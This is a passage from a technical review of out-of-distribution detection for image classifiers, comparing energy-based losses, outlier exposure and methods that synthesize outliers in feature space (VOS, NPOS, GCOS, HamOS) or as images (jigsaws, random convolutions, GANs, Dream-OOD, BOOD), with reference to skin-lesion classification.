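On driving scenes, VOS beat the hinge loss by ten points. On everyday objects, the gap was only 2.2 points, less than the standard deviation of 2.9 that Du and colleagues report for VOS over three runs. On the same objects, the logistic loss with fixed class weights did slightly worse than the hinge loss, so the learned weights may explain part of VOS's advantage.

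Du and colleagues call their loss "hyperparameter-free". It has no margins to tune, but they still had to choose how heavily to weight it. At the largest weight they tried, FPR95 reached 99.33% on their validation data.

### Newer energy losses

A later comparison reversed the order of the two losses. In *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) looked for unexpected obstacles in the 3D points recorded by a car's laser scanner. They made outliers by lifting patches of road surface into small bumps, then trained the same network with four losses. FPR95 was 20.65% with the hinge loss and 25.07% with the logistic loss from VOS. But the logistic loss had the higher average precision, which rewards putting true obstacles at the top of the list, at 9.81% against 5.31%. The better choice therefore seems to depend on the task and the measure.

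The third loss comes from *Dual Energy-Based Model with Open-World Uncertainty Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen and Ding, 2025). It is also meant to give ID data low energy and OOD data higher energy, and its FPR95 in this test was 19.45%, slightly better than the hinge loss's.

Li and colleagues' own loss did much better, at 9.60%. It gives each of the K classes a second, "negative" logit and computes

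ΔE = log Σ exp(negative logits) − log Σ exp(ordinary logits)

A logistic loss then makes ΔE low for familiar points and high for outliers. The loss uses no margins, and it gives outliers 100 times the weight of familiar points because outliers are rare in a scan. Adding a constant to all 2K logits leaves ΔE unchanged, so the arbitrary energy level no longer matters.

In a softmax over all 2K outputs, ΔE is the log of the ratio of the probability on the negative outputs to the probability on the ordinary ones. Training on ΔE therefore amounts to training a classifier with extra outputs reserved for outliers, much like the extra class that did badly in Du and colleagues' test. Li and colleagues, however, put these outputs on a separate branch, so they don't compete directly with the labels the car uses. Even so, the quality of the ordinary segmentation fell from 52.73 to 48.98 on a 100-point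 scale.

Shah's results also suggest that an extra output for outliers is worth reconsidering. A classifier with a sixth output for outliers had an AUROC of at least 99.9% on cars, textures and flowers, while energy fine-tuning had 93.8%, 94.2% and 95.2%. Shah treats the classifier's results as an upper bound because it assumes labelled outliers from the start, but both methods were trained on the same 1,600 outlier images.

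Shah also found that energy fine-tuning changes the features as well as the logits. Before fine-tuning, the distance from a test image to the nearest training images in feature space separated leaves from flowers with an AUROC of 81%. Afterwards the AUROC was 98%, so the network had moved flowers away from leaves. The 81% figure deserves some caution because the same plot gives the softmax score 58% on flowers, while the main results give 41.5%, a discrepancy that a reversed sign could explain.

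### Real photographs as outliers

Training on outliers became popular before the energy score did. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned classifiers on large collections of real images that contained none of the test outliers. Their method, outlier exposure, adds this loss for each outlier to the usual cross-entropy:

L_OE = −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k

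The outlier term is smallest when all K classes are equally probable, so it trains the classifier to spread probability evenly across classes on outliers. There is no separate inlier term because cross-entropy already raises the detector's score, the largest softmax probability, on inlier images.

Either kind of outlier loss can be at its minimum for an image when the other is high. Three logits of 10 minimize the outlier exposure loss, but their energy is −11.1, which gives a squared hinge loss of 37 when m_out is −5. Logits of 4, −4 and −5 give a hinge loss of zero, although the top probability is 99.95%. Outlier exposure always shrinks the differences between an outlier's logits, an effect that *AOE* (2026) describes as over-softening, but it doesn't control the overall size of the logits.

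Liu and colleagues compared both kinds of fine-tuning on the same outliers, averaging over six test collections (figures in percent):

| Trained on | Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Energy, no fine-tuning | 33.01 | 91.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 8.53 | 98.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy fine-tuning | 3.32 | 98.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy, no fine-tuning | 73.60 | 79.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 58.10 | 85.19 |
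| CIFAR-100 | Energy fine-tuning | 47.55 | 88.46 |

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from training on outliers, and the energy loss added a smaller gain. Classification error changed by about half a percentage point at most. Each result comes from a single fine-tuning run, and the methods differ in both loss and score, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the score.

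The improvement also varied widely between collections. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, energy fine-tuning cut FPR95 from 85.82% to 28.97% on house numbers, but only from 81.04% to 67.23% on iSUN, a set of scene photographs, even though the outlier set used for training was huge and varied.

That set was 80 Million Tiny Images, scraped from the web. According to Lero, an Irish software research centre, its doctoral researcher Abeba Birhane found racist and misogynistic labels in the dataset. The creators withdrew it and asked others to delete their copies, as Biometric Update reported in July 2020, so nobody can now properly repeat these experiments with the original outliers.

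The size of the outlier dataset was probably not essential, since Hendrycks and colleagues often used only about 1% of it, and 50,000 images worked nearly as well. Variety mattered more. When they exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to outliers from 10 classes of CIFAR-100, the area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5%. With 30 classes it was 85.1%, and further classes added little.

The training outliers didn't have to resemble the test images either. A house-number classifier trained with ordinary photographs as outliers became better at rejecting emojis. Giving more weight to the hardest outliers improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly worsened detection of noise, so outliers close to the training data are not enough on their own.

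### Why medicine lacks such a set

An outlier set must not contain any of the classes the classifier was trained on. For CIFAR-10, researchers could remove the images that also appeared in that dataset. For the skin-lesion classifier, a dermatologist would have to check that no outlier photograph shows melanoma or any of the other four trained diagnoses, sometimes with a biopsy. Overlooking a melanoma is dangerous because it trains the detector to reject melanomas. Varied outliers are also hard to collect, since many diseases are missing from the classifier's training data because they are rare.

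Clearly unrelated images are much easier to find. Public X-rays or ordinary photographs could serve as outliers for a skin-lesion classifier, much as 1,600 web images did for Shah's apple leaves. But they can't provide examples of an unseen disease in the same kind of photograph.

Using synthetic outliers avoids the work of collecting and checking real ones, and it needn't reduce accuracy much. With PASCAL-VOC as the training data and MS-COCO as the test data, Du and colleagues measured an AUROC of 90.18% for outlier exposure with real photographs and 88.70% for VOS, which used no outside images.

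## How are outliers made in feature space?

VOS requires no outside images because it samples its outliers from a statistical model of the classifier's own feature vectors. Du and colleagues chose feature space mainly because it has far fewer dimensions than pixel space. Making outlier images would also require a generative model, such as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. Such models are hard to optimize, whereas VOS only has to sample points in the output space of the classifier's existing feature extractor. However, people can't inspect these outliers by eye because they have no corresponding images.

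### From a queue of features to an outlier

During training, VOS keeps a queue of recent feature vectors for each class. Each iteration adds the newest vectors and drops the same number of old ones, so the stored features stay current as the network changes. Du and colleagues used queues of 1,000 vectors on PASCAL-VOC and 300 on the driving scenes, where some classes had few objects.

VOS then assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud. Write h_i for the feature vector of training example i, N_k for the number of vectors in class k and N for the total. The class means and the covariance are

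μ_k = (1/N_k) Σ_{i in class k} h_i

Σ = (1/N) Σ_k Σ_{i in class k} (h_i − μ_k)(h_i − μ_k)ᵀ

The covariance Σ describes the shape and orientation of the cloud, and all classes share it. The object detector has 1,024 features, so 1,000 vectors from a single class are too few to estimate a usable covariance. The estimated variance would be exactly zero along at least 25 directions. Pooling the 20 classes of PASCAL-VOC provides 20,000 vectors. But a shared Σ gives the same shape to a class whose features form a long, thin cloud and one whose features form a round cloud.

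Next, VOS draws 10,000 random points from each class's Gaussian and computes the probability density of each point v:

p(v) = (2π)^(−m/2) |Σ|^(−1/2) exp(−½ (v − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_k))

Here m is the number of features. Formally, a draw counts as an outlier if its density is below a small threshold ε, but in practice Du and colleagues keep only the least likely draw for each class. They feed that vector directly into the last layer, as they would a real image's features, and VOS's logistic loss then raises the resulting energy.

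On PASCAL-VOC, VOS adds outliers only in the last third of training, from iteration 12,000 of 18,000. Before that, the features don't separate the classes well enough for the Gaussians to be useful. Du and colleagues compared starting points, using PASCAL-VOC pictures with added speckle noise as OOD data. Starting at iteration 2,000 gave an AUROC of 78.55%, compared with 83.41% for iteration 12,000. The choice of layer mattered less. Sampling outliers one layer earlier lowered the AUROC on MS-COCO by about half a point.

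### How far out is the least likely of 10,000 draws?

The density formula contains a squared distance, (v − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_k). Its square root is the Mahalanobis radius, the distance from the class mean with each direction measured in units of its own standard deviation. Density falls as this radius grows, so the least likely draw has the largest radius.

If the features really are Gaussian, probability theory gives the size of that radius. The squared radius is a sum of m independent squared standard normal variables, so it follows a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom. A typical draw has a radius of about √m, and the most extreme of 10,000 draws lies near the 99.99th percentile. The results of this calculation are:

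| Number of features | Typical radius | Least likely of 10,000 | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 4.3 | about 200% |
| 128 (WideResNet for CIFAR-10) | 11.3 | 14.0 | 24% |
| 1,024 (object detector) | 32.0 | 34.7 | 8% |
| 2,048 (ResNet-50 for skin lesions) | 45.3 | 47.9 | 6% |

The outlier is about 2.7 units further out than a typical draw in each of the last three rows, because the radius has a standard deviation of about 0.7 however many features there are, and the most extreme of 10,000 draws is nearly four standard deviations out. The typical radius grows with the square root of the number of features, so 2.7 units becomes a smaller share of it. Drawing more candidates hardly helps. With 2,048 features, going from 10,000 draws to a million would increase the radius of the least likely draw only from about 47.9 to 48.6.

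Two-dimensional pictures of VOS, including the one Du and colleagues use to introduce it, can therefore be misleading. In two dimensions, the outlier is three times as far from the class mean as a typical point and lies well outside the cloud. In 2,048 dimensions, two ordinary members of a class are about 64.0 units apart, and the outlier is about 65.9 units from an ordinary member, which is only 3% further.

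VOS assumes that features are Gaussian, but real features may have heavier tails, in which case some genuine training features will lie further out than the synthetic outliers. Even when the features are Gaussian, VOS places its outliers just beyond the edge of each class, because Du and colleagues wanted a compact boundary around the training data. Such a boundary may or may not be enough to detect a knee X-ray.

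The same calculation casts doubt on one of their tuning results. When they kept the ten least likely draws per class instead of one, AUROC on the speckled pictures dropped from 83.41% to 74.33%. But with 1,024 features, the least likely draw should have a radius of about 34.7 and the tenth least likely about 34.2, so distance is unlikely to explain the drop. The number of outliers also changed, and FPR95 did not rise steadily with it. FPR95 was 54.69% with one draw, 74.03% with six, 60.12% with eight and 76.25% with ten.

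Placing the outliers carefully helped, but perhaps less than one would expect from the procedure. On MS-COCO, VOS reached an AUROC of 88.70%, compared with 85.98% when the outliers were plain Gaussian noise generated without reference to any class. Adding Gaussian noise to ordinary training features did much worse, at 68.02%, presumably because many of the resulting points still looked like training features.

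### Starting from sparsely surrounded features

In *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, Tao, Du and colleagues (2023) call the Gaussian assumption strong and restrictive. Their method, NPOS, uses the distances between training features to estimate how crowded each part of feature space is, without assuming a formula for the shape of a class.

The method first rescales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance from each one to its k-th nearest neighbour. A large distance means that the vector has few others around it, so NPOS treats the vectors with the largest distances as lying on the boundary of the training data. Around each boundary vector h(x_i), it draws several candidates by adding Gaussian noise:

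v ~ N(h(x_i), σ²I)

Here σ sets the size of the noise and I is the identity matrix, so the noise is equally strong in every direction. For each boundary vector, NPOS then keeps the candidate with the largest distance to its k-th nearest training feature.

NPOS's sampling procedure is a shortcut for a cleaner one called rejection sampling, which would draw points from the estimated density of all the training features and accept only those where the density is below a fixed threshold. Most of these points would fall in dense regions and be rejected, so Tao and colleagues start from the sparse regions instead. NPOS also replaces the fixed threshold with a comparison among candidates, so it keeps the most remote candidates in a batch even if none of them is far from the training features.

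In *OVOR*, Huang, Chen and Hsu (2024) used NPOS outliers to train a classifier that learns its classes in successive batches without storing old images. They found that NPOS can produce outliers that "actually lie within the training samples". This could happen, for example, when a sparsely surrounded feature sits in a gap between two clumps of the same class, and noise moves it into one of them instead of away from the data.

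The squared hinge loss penalizes such mistakes heavily. Huang and colleagues set the outlier margin at −3. A misplaced outlier with an energy of −24 is 21 units short of that margin and would add 441 to a squared loss, even though a low energy is correct for a point among the training features. They replaced the square with the Huber loss, which grows linearly for large errors and gives 20.5 for the same point. With ten batches of classes from ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, average accuracy was 75.61% with the Huber loss and 73.75% with the squared loss. Without any outliers it was 73.34%, so outliers improved accuracy much less with the squared loss.

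In Tao and colleagues' own experiments, NPOS did much better than VOS. They fine-tuned CLIP-B/16, a network pretrained on images and their captions, on 100 ImageNet classes. Averaged over four OOD collections, NPOS had an FPR95 of 5.76% and an AUROC of 98.74%, compared with 19.16% and 95.69% for VOS. The gap in FPR95 was smaller for a variant listed as VOS+, which had 15.08%. But NPOS changes more than the outliers, since it also trains the features of each class to gather tightly around a central vector, and at test time it uses a softmax over the similarities to those vectors instead of the energy.

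### Moving along directions in which the features barely vary

A Gaussian draw moves away from the class mean in all directions at once, and in ordinary distance it moves furthest along the directions in which the class varies most. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (GCOS) instead finds directions in which the training features hardly vary, so that even a small step along one of them produces an unusual point.

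To find these directions, GCOS uses principal component analysis, which splits the variation of the features into perpendicular directions and ranks them by variance. It sets aside the top directions that together account for 90% of the variance and uses the rest. For a class mean μ and a low-variance direction u, the outlier is

z = μ + αu

with a random sign for the direction, so only the step size α remains to be chosen. GCOS chooses it with the help of training images held back for this purpose. It computes the Mahalanobis scores of their features and takes the 95th and 99th percentiles. A binary search finds the values of α at which the outlier would reach each percentile, and GCOS picks α at random between the two. The distance thus depends on how far real features stray, not on the tail of a fitted Gaussian.

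To compare GCOS with VOS, suppose the features are Gaussian with 128 dimensions. GCOS outliers then have a Mahalanobis radius between about 12.5 and 13.0, which is less than the 14.0 of a VOS outlier. The VOS outlier's distance is spread over all 128 directions, so it is on average about 1.2 standard deviations from the mean along each, compared with 1 for an ordinary feature vector. A GCOS outlier is exactly at the mean along 127 directions and more than 12 standard deviations away along the last one, which practically never happens with an ordinary vector.

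Yet GCOS outliers can be very close to the class mean in Euclidean distance. If the standard deviation along the chosen direction is 0.01, the outlier is only about 0.13 away. The last layer is linear, so if the class weight vectors have length 1, neither the logits nor the energy can differ from their values at the class mean by more than 0.13. To give the outlier a clearly higher energy, training has to increase the weights along that direction or change the features.

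GCOS does this with a loss that requires the energy of outliers to exceed that of training features by a margin, which it recalculates for each batch. (The printed score lacks the minus sign of the energy, which would reverse the effect.) The experiments concentrate on near-OOD data. These are the AUROCs in percent, all using the energy score:

| Training data | OOD data | No outliers | VOS | GCOS, main result | GCOS, mean of five runs |
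|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Digits in swapped colours | 85.60 | 94.71 | 99.50 | 92.90 |
| Ten dog breeds | Similar breeds | 88.35 | 99.25 | 99.55 | 97.39 |
| Intact industrial parts | Defective parts | 94.86 | 80.37 | 95.61 | 98.71 |
| Retinas, graded for diabetic damage | Retinas with other diseases | 69.74 | 70.52 | 79.23 | 76.60 |

GCOS beats VOS on all four tasks in the main results. When GCOS's results are averaged over five runs, however, VOS's single reported figures are better on digits and dogs. GCOS has a clear lead on defective parts in both comparisons, and VOS did 14 points worse there than training without outliers. The retina task is the closest to the skin-lesion example. GCOS keeps most of its AUROC gain on that task over the five runs, but its FPR95 rises from 73% to 80%, the same as VOS's. The retinas with other diseases also come from a different image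 collection, so some of what the detectors picked up may be a difference between cameras.

GCOS's advantage didn't extend to a more standard test. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on four other datasets, including textures and scenes, average AUROC was 78.47% with GCOS and 80.76% with Gaussian outliers and VOS's loss. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, both methods averaged 90.77%.

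### Sampling on a sphere when some classes are rare

Many medical datasets are long-tailed, with thousands of images of common conditions and very few of rare ones. A detector trained on such data can reject a rare but valid diagnosis as out-of-distribution, or accept out-of-distribution images because it has learned the boundary of the rare class poorly. *VMF-GOS* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by generating the same number of outliers for every class, however few training images the class has.

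They also replace the Gaussian with the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which describes points on the surface of a sphere. This suits networks that rescale feature vectors to length 1, since only the direction of a vector then matters. For a class with mean direction μ, the density of a unit vector z is

p(z) = C(κ) exp(κ μᵀz)

where C(κ) is a normalizing constant and κ, the concentration, says how tightly the class clusters around its mean direction. The product μᵀz is the cosine of the angle between the vector and that mean.

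Peng and colleagues use the fact that, for large κ, the quantity ξ = 2κ(1 − μᵀz) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom, where d is the dimension of the space. It plays the same role here as the squared Mahalanobis radius does for VOS. Instead of making thousands of draws and keeping the most extreme one, they choose ξ directly, at random between two and three standard deviations above its mean. They then convert it into a cosine t = 1 − ξ/(2κ), pick a random unit vector v⊥ at right angles to μ, and form

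z = tμ + √(1 − t²) v⊥

For example, if d = 128 and κ = 500, the chi-square distribution has a mean of 127 and a standard deviation of about 16, so ξ lies between about 159 and 175. An ordinary feature vector then makes an angle of about 29 degrees with the class mean, and the outliers lie in a ring between 33 and 34 degrees. The square root of ξ is between 12.6 and 13.2, compared with 14.0 for VOS, so these outliers are also slightly closer to the class mean.

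The tests used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. Peng and colleagues compared their method with outlier exposure using real photographs, but not with VOS. On the CIFAR-100 version, average AUROC over six OOD collections was 77.05% for their method and 72.91% for outlier exposure. Their synthetic outliers gave a higher AUROC than the real photographs on house numbers (98.38% against 77.61%), but a lower one on textures (71.10% against 76.71%) and on the Places365 scenes (67.94% against 75.80%).

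These gains also depended on ODIN, an older detection method that slightly alters each test image to make the classifier more confident before computing the score. On CIFAR-100, the new method with ODIN raised the AUROC from 71.52% for the baseline network to 77.05%, but with the plain energy score, the kind of detector considered here, it lowered the AUROC from 71.53% to 70.29%.

### Chains of outliers between classes

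VOS tests each draw against only one class, so it may accept a point that is very unlikely for a melanoma but ordinary for a mole. Training would then raise the energy of valid moles. VOS outliers also vary little in difficulty, because the most extreme draws all have nearly the same radius. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li and Zhang, 2025) addresses both problems with a method called HamOS. Its plots of feature space show some VOS outliers inside classes and NPOS outliers bunched together, although flattening many dimensions into two can distort distances.

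HamOS adds a small network that maps the features onto a sphere. For each class, it finds the nearest other classes and starts a chain of points midway between the two class means. It measures how foreign a point z is by its average distance to the two classes, u and v:

D(z) = ½ [d_k(z, u) + d_k(z, v)]

where d_k is the distance to the k-th nearest training feature in that class. It then moves the point by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that borrows from mechanics. The point behaves like a ball on a landscape whose height is −log D(z), so it tends to roll towards places far from both classes. In each round, the method gives the ball a random push and follows its motion for a number of small steps. It then accepts or rejects the new position according to the change in total energy. This is the mechanical energy of the ball and has nothing to do with the energy score.

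A second test rejects any position where the estimated density of training features is much higher than at the starting point. Unlike VOS's test, it checks every class, which keeps the chain from entering a third class. Each accepted position becomes an outlier and the start of the next round. Early outliers in a chain lie close to the midpoint and later ones can be further away, so the network trains on easy and hard cases.

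Li and Zhang fine-tuned pretrained networks with several methods and compared their FPR95. CIDER, in the third row, trains features to form tight, well-separated classes on a sphere but uses no outliers:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 42.37 | 58.55 | 45.96 |
| NPOS | 14.39 | 51.41 | 50.41 |
| CIDER | 16.28 | 49.64 | 46.31 |
| HamOS | 10.48 | 46.68 | 44.59 |

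HamOS had the lowest average on all three datasets. The paper's headline figure of 27.17% on CIFAR-10 is a relative improvement over NPOS, equal to 3.9 percentage points. VOS's result on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 21 points across runs, so its average there is not very informative. On ImageNet, VOS came within 1.4 points of HamOS and beat NPOS, whereas Tao and colleagues found that NPOS beat VOS on 100 ImageNet classes with a different network.

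The comparison between HamOS and CIDER comes closest to measuring the outliers' contribution, because HamOS shapes its features with CIDER's loss and, by default, detects out-of-distribution images by their distance to the training features instead of their energy. Adding the outliers lowered FPR95 by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10, 3.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet. NPOS also uses outliers, but it did worse than CIDER on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

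## How are outliers made as images?

An outlier can also be a complete image, which the classifier processes from the first layer to the last, as it would a new photograph from a clinic. The easiest way to make one is to damage a training image. Generative models can instead produce new images, and some methods stop such a model before it has produced an image.

### Damaging the training images

Ordinary data augmentation changes training images in ways that keep them valid, for instance by mirroring them. In *Negative Data Augmentation*, Sinha, Ayush and colleagues (2021) changed images so that they were no longer valid. The first five operations in this table are theirs. Narayanaswamy and colleagues combined the jigsaw with the last two.

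| Operation | What it does | What mostly survives | What it mostly destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | Cuts the image into a grid and shuffles the pieces | Colours, texture inside each piece | Overall shape and layout |
| Stitching | Joins half of one image to half of another | Colours and texture of each half | Whole objects |
| Cutout | Fills a rectangle with its average colour | Everything outside the rectangle | Detail inside it |
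| CutMix | Fills a rectangle from another image | Local texture | Consistency between regions |
| Mixup | Averages two images about equally | Faint outlines of both | Contrast, clean texture |
| AugMix | Blends distorted copies of one image | General colours, large shapes | Sharp edges, fine detail |
| Large random convolution | Replaces each pixel with a random weighted sum of its surroundings | Shapes larger than the kernel | Colours, fine texture |

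Sinha and colleagues wanted outliers close to the training data. Random noise would also be a valid outlier, but they expect a network to learn little from it because it is so far from any real image. Convolutional networks are good at detecting local detail but often miss the overall arrangement. Shuffling the pieces of a photograph changes that arrangement while preserving the local detail the network already uses.

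Sinha and colleagues trained GANs with these images as additional fakes for the discriminator. This typically widened the gap between the discriminator's scores for real images and their jigsaw versions from nearly zero to about 10 logits. The generator's images also improved. On CIFAR-10, their Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, fell from 18.64 to 12.61. The distance rose to 124.32 when the extra fakes were mirrored photographs, because these are normally still valid photographs.

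The evidence on detection was weaker. When Sinha and colleagues used the discriminator as a detector, jigsaws raised its average AUROC only from 57% to 63%. In this method, the image operations alone make the outliers and the GAN trains on them, although Narayanaswamy and colleagues describe it as making outliers with the aid of generative models.

### The recipe for medical images

Narayanaswamy and colleagues make outlier images in one of two ways, chosen at random at each training iteration. The first applies AugMix at a high severity setting (11), then cuts the result into 16 pieces and shuffles them. The second applies a random convolution with a kernel between 9 and 19 pixels wide.

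The jigsaw cuts a 224-pixel skin photograph into 16 pieces, each 56 pixels square. Shuffling them doesn't change any pixel values, so the average colour stays the same and a piece from the middle of a mole still looks like mole. But shuffling destroys the mole's outline and creates straight seams where pieces from different places meet. Sixteen pieces have about 21 trillion arrangements, compared with 24 for the two-by-two grid that worked best for Sinha and colleagues.

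*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) was designed to make harmless variations of an image. It runs the image through three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating it, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels. It then averages the three results with random weights and blends that average with the original. By default, the original contributes half of the final image on average. The method includes this blending because a long chain of operations can quickly produce something unrealistic.

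In their comparisons, Narayanaswamy and colleagues also use AugMix to make inliers. AugMix therefore affects both the inlier and outlier terms of the energy loss, and the jigsaw probably contributes most to making the outliers unlike the training data.

Random convolutions also began as harmless augmentation. In *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) draw new random weights each time and compute each output pixel from a k by k neighbourhood in all three colour channels. The weights have mean zero and variance 1/(3k²), which keeps the range of pixel values about the same. With k = 19, each output colour is a weighted sum of 1,083 input values. The convolution changes the colour of an evenly coloured area but keeps it even, and it scrambles detail smaller than the kernel. With k = 1, it changes only the colours.

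Xu and colleagues used kernels of up to 7 pixels and kept the original labels. According to *Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization* (2023), large kernels are poor for augmentation because they add too much randomness and distort the meaning of the image. Narayanaswamy and colleagues use larger kernels to make outliers because of this randomness and distortion.

A kernel of a given size destroys less of the shape in a larger image, but they used the same range of kernel sizes for two very different image sizes. On their 32-pixel images, a kernel of 9 to 19 pixels spans 28% to 59% of the width, so little shape can survive. On a 224-pixel skin photograph, it spans only 4% to 8%. Xu and colleagues' 7-pixel kernel spans a quarter of a 28-pixel handwritten digit, and their network still had to recognise the digit. A mole 100 pixels wide will therefore probably keep its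 outline even with the largest kernel, though with strange colours and texture.

The jigsaw keeps local texture but breaks the layout, while the convolution changes texture and colour but keeps much of the layout. Using both is useful because networks tend to memorize particular distortions. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier findings that training on some kinds of blur can fail to help with others. Similarly, a detector trained only on jigsaws might learn to detect straight seams, which a knee X-ray doesn't have.

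Damaging an image can also fail to turn it into an outlier. One of the datasets in *Know Your Space* contains microscope images of bowel tissue, and one of its nine categories is empty background. Shuffling the pieces of a background image gives almost the same image, which the outlier loss would then teach the classifier to reject.

### GANs that aim for the edge of the data

A GAN's generator normally learns to imitate the training data. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) adds a second goal, which is to produce images on which the classifier is undecided. In the notation of *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019), the generator minimizes

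β · average of KL(U ‖ p(y | x)) + average of log(1 − D(x))

over its own images x. D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here a measure of how far the classifier's probabilities are from the uniform distribution U. A typical mole photograph would do badly on the first term because the classifier is confident about it, and television static would do badly on the second because it is obviously fake. The best compromise should lie at the sparsely populated edge of the training data, and β controls how close to the data it is.

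During training, the classifier minimizes the same KL term, which equals the outlier exposure loss minus the constant log K. The method therefore amounts to outlier exposure with generated images.

Once the classifier gives uniform probabilities on everything outside the training data, the first term is close to zero for all such images, so only the discriminator's term, which rewards realism, still distinguishes between them. If the generator becomes too realistic, it produces valid images, and the classifier learns to be unsure about them. This may help explain why GAN outliers lowered classification accuracy from 87.64% to 79.52% in a later comparison on 100 ImageNet classes.

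### Dream-OOD, step by step

Du, Sun and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Dream the Impossible*, where they replaced the GAN with Stable Diffusion. This diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, guided by a text prompt. It learned the link between text and pictures from five billion captioned web images.

Outliers are hard to describe in a prompt because the most useful ones lie close to the training data, and words are too coarse to distinguish them from it. Du and colleagues' method, Dream-OOD, therefore replaces the word in the prompt with a point from feature space.

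To do this, it first has to make image features and words comparable. Stable Diffusion's text encoder turns each class name y into a vector T(y). Dream-OOD keeps that encoder fixed and trains an image encoder, whose output z it rescales to length 1, with the loss

L = −log [exp(T(y) · z / t) / Σ_j exp(T(y_j) · z / t)]

This is cross-entropy with the class-name vectors in place of learned class weights, and the temperature t is set to 0.1. After training, the features of hen pictures point in about the same direction as the vector for "hen".

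Dream-OOD then samples an unlikely feature vector with the NPOS procedure. It rescales this vector to the length of the class-name vector and puts it in the prompt in place of the class name. Stable Diffusion generates a picture from the altered prompt. Du and colleagues made 1,000 pictures per class, or 100,000 in total, and used them to train a new classifier with cross-entropy and the logistic energy loss from VOS.

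More noise in the sampling step makes the pictures stranger. Detection was best with a variance of 0.03, where the pictures made from "jellyfish" or "ladybug" features had drifted away from the class. A variance of 0.2 produced far-OOD pictures, which didn't improve detection. Those tests used everyday photographs, so we can't tell from them whether far-OOD pictures would help a skin-lesion classifier reject X-rays.

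Simpler ways of altering the prompt were less reliable. Averaging the vectors of two class names tended to give a normal picture of a known class rather than a mixture. Adding noise to a class-name vector tended to give either a normal picture or something unrelated. Prompts that named the 900 ImageNet classes outside the training set also gave worse outliers than Dream-OOD.

Dream-OOD can also make inliers. Du and colleagues start from features in crowded regions, use less noise, and label each picture with the class of its starting point. A noise variance of 0.01 worked best. At 0.03, the variance they chose for outliers, accuracy on ImageNet was the same as without any added pictures. Only a small change in settings separates an inlier from an outlier, although the two sets of pictures aren't directly comparable because their starting points differ.

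### Aiming at a boundary

NPOS sampling looks for sparse regions, which may be far from any boundary the classifier uses. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, keep Dream-OOD's text-aligned features and its use of Stable Diffusion but choose the outliers differently. They repeatedly move each training feature a small step in the direction that makes its correct label less likely:

z ← z + α · sign(gradient of the classification loss)

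BOOD measures a feature's distance to the decision boundary by counting the steps before its predicted class changes. Each step changes every coordinate by α = 0.015. BOOD keeps the 5% of features with the shortest distances, moves each one across the boundary and two steps further, and decodes the result into an image.

Moving a feature across the boundary between two known classes may simply put it in the other class, though. The feature of a mole image, for example, could decode into a melanoma, which would be dangerous to train on as an outlier. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that too many steps can move a feature back into the ID region. They tried zero to five extra steps and found that two worked best.

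Mislabelled outliers can badly damage a detector. In one control experiment, the selected features were decoded without being moved, so the pictures still belonged to the training classes. A detector trained on them usually ranked familiar images as stranger than real outliers. Its AUROC on the test collections for a CIFAR-100 classifier was 7.83%, compared with 97.42% for the full method.

*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a real photograph instead of a feature vector. For a photograph of a panda, for example, a multimodal language model lists other things in the scene, such as bamboo, a tourist or a railing. A diffusion model then redraws the photograph with this list as the prompt, replacing the panda with its surroundings while keeping the style and setting similar.

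A ResNet-50 computes the energy of the new picture, and the method uses the gradient of that energy to adjust the diffusion model's starting noise. It does this three times. Following the gradient through every denoising step would take a lot of computation, so Li and colleagues use an approximation that skips those steps. Minimizing their loss as printed would lower the energy and make the picture look more familiar. That conflicts with the aim of removing the panda, unless the adjustment is only meant to keep the picture near the boundary. They use the finished pictures to fine-tune CLIP, not the ResNet.

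### Where an outlier is chosen and where it enters

"Pixel space" and "feature space" can describe either where a method chooses an outlier or where it feeds that outlier into the network. VOS does both in feature space, and the jigsaw method does both in pixel space. Dream-OOD chooses its outliers in feature space but feeds them in as images.

A synthetic outlier made as an image passes through the whole feature extractor, so the loss on it can change how every layer responds to unusual images. An outlier made as a vector enters just before the last layer and skips the extractor.

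*Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion* (Gao, He and Pu, 2024) uses an entry point between these two. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. This latent is separate from the classifier's feature space. The paper's method, Outlier Aware Learning, samples an unusual vector from the features of a pretrained vision transformer, much as NPOS does, and uses it to guide Stable Diffusion. It then keeps the resulting latent without decoding it.

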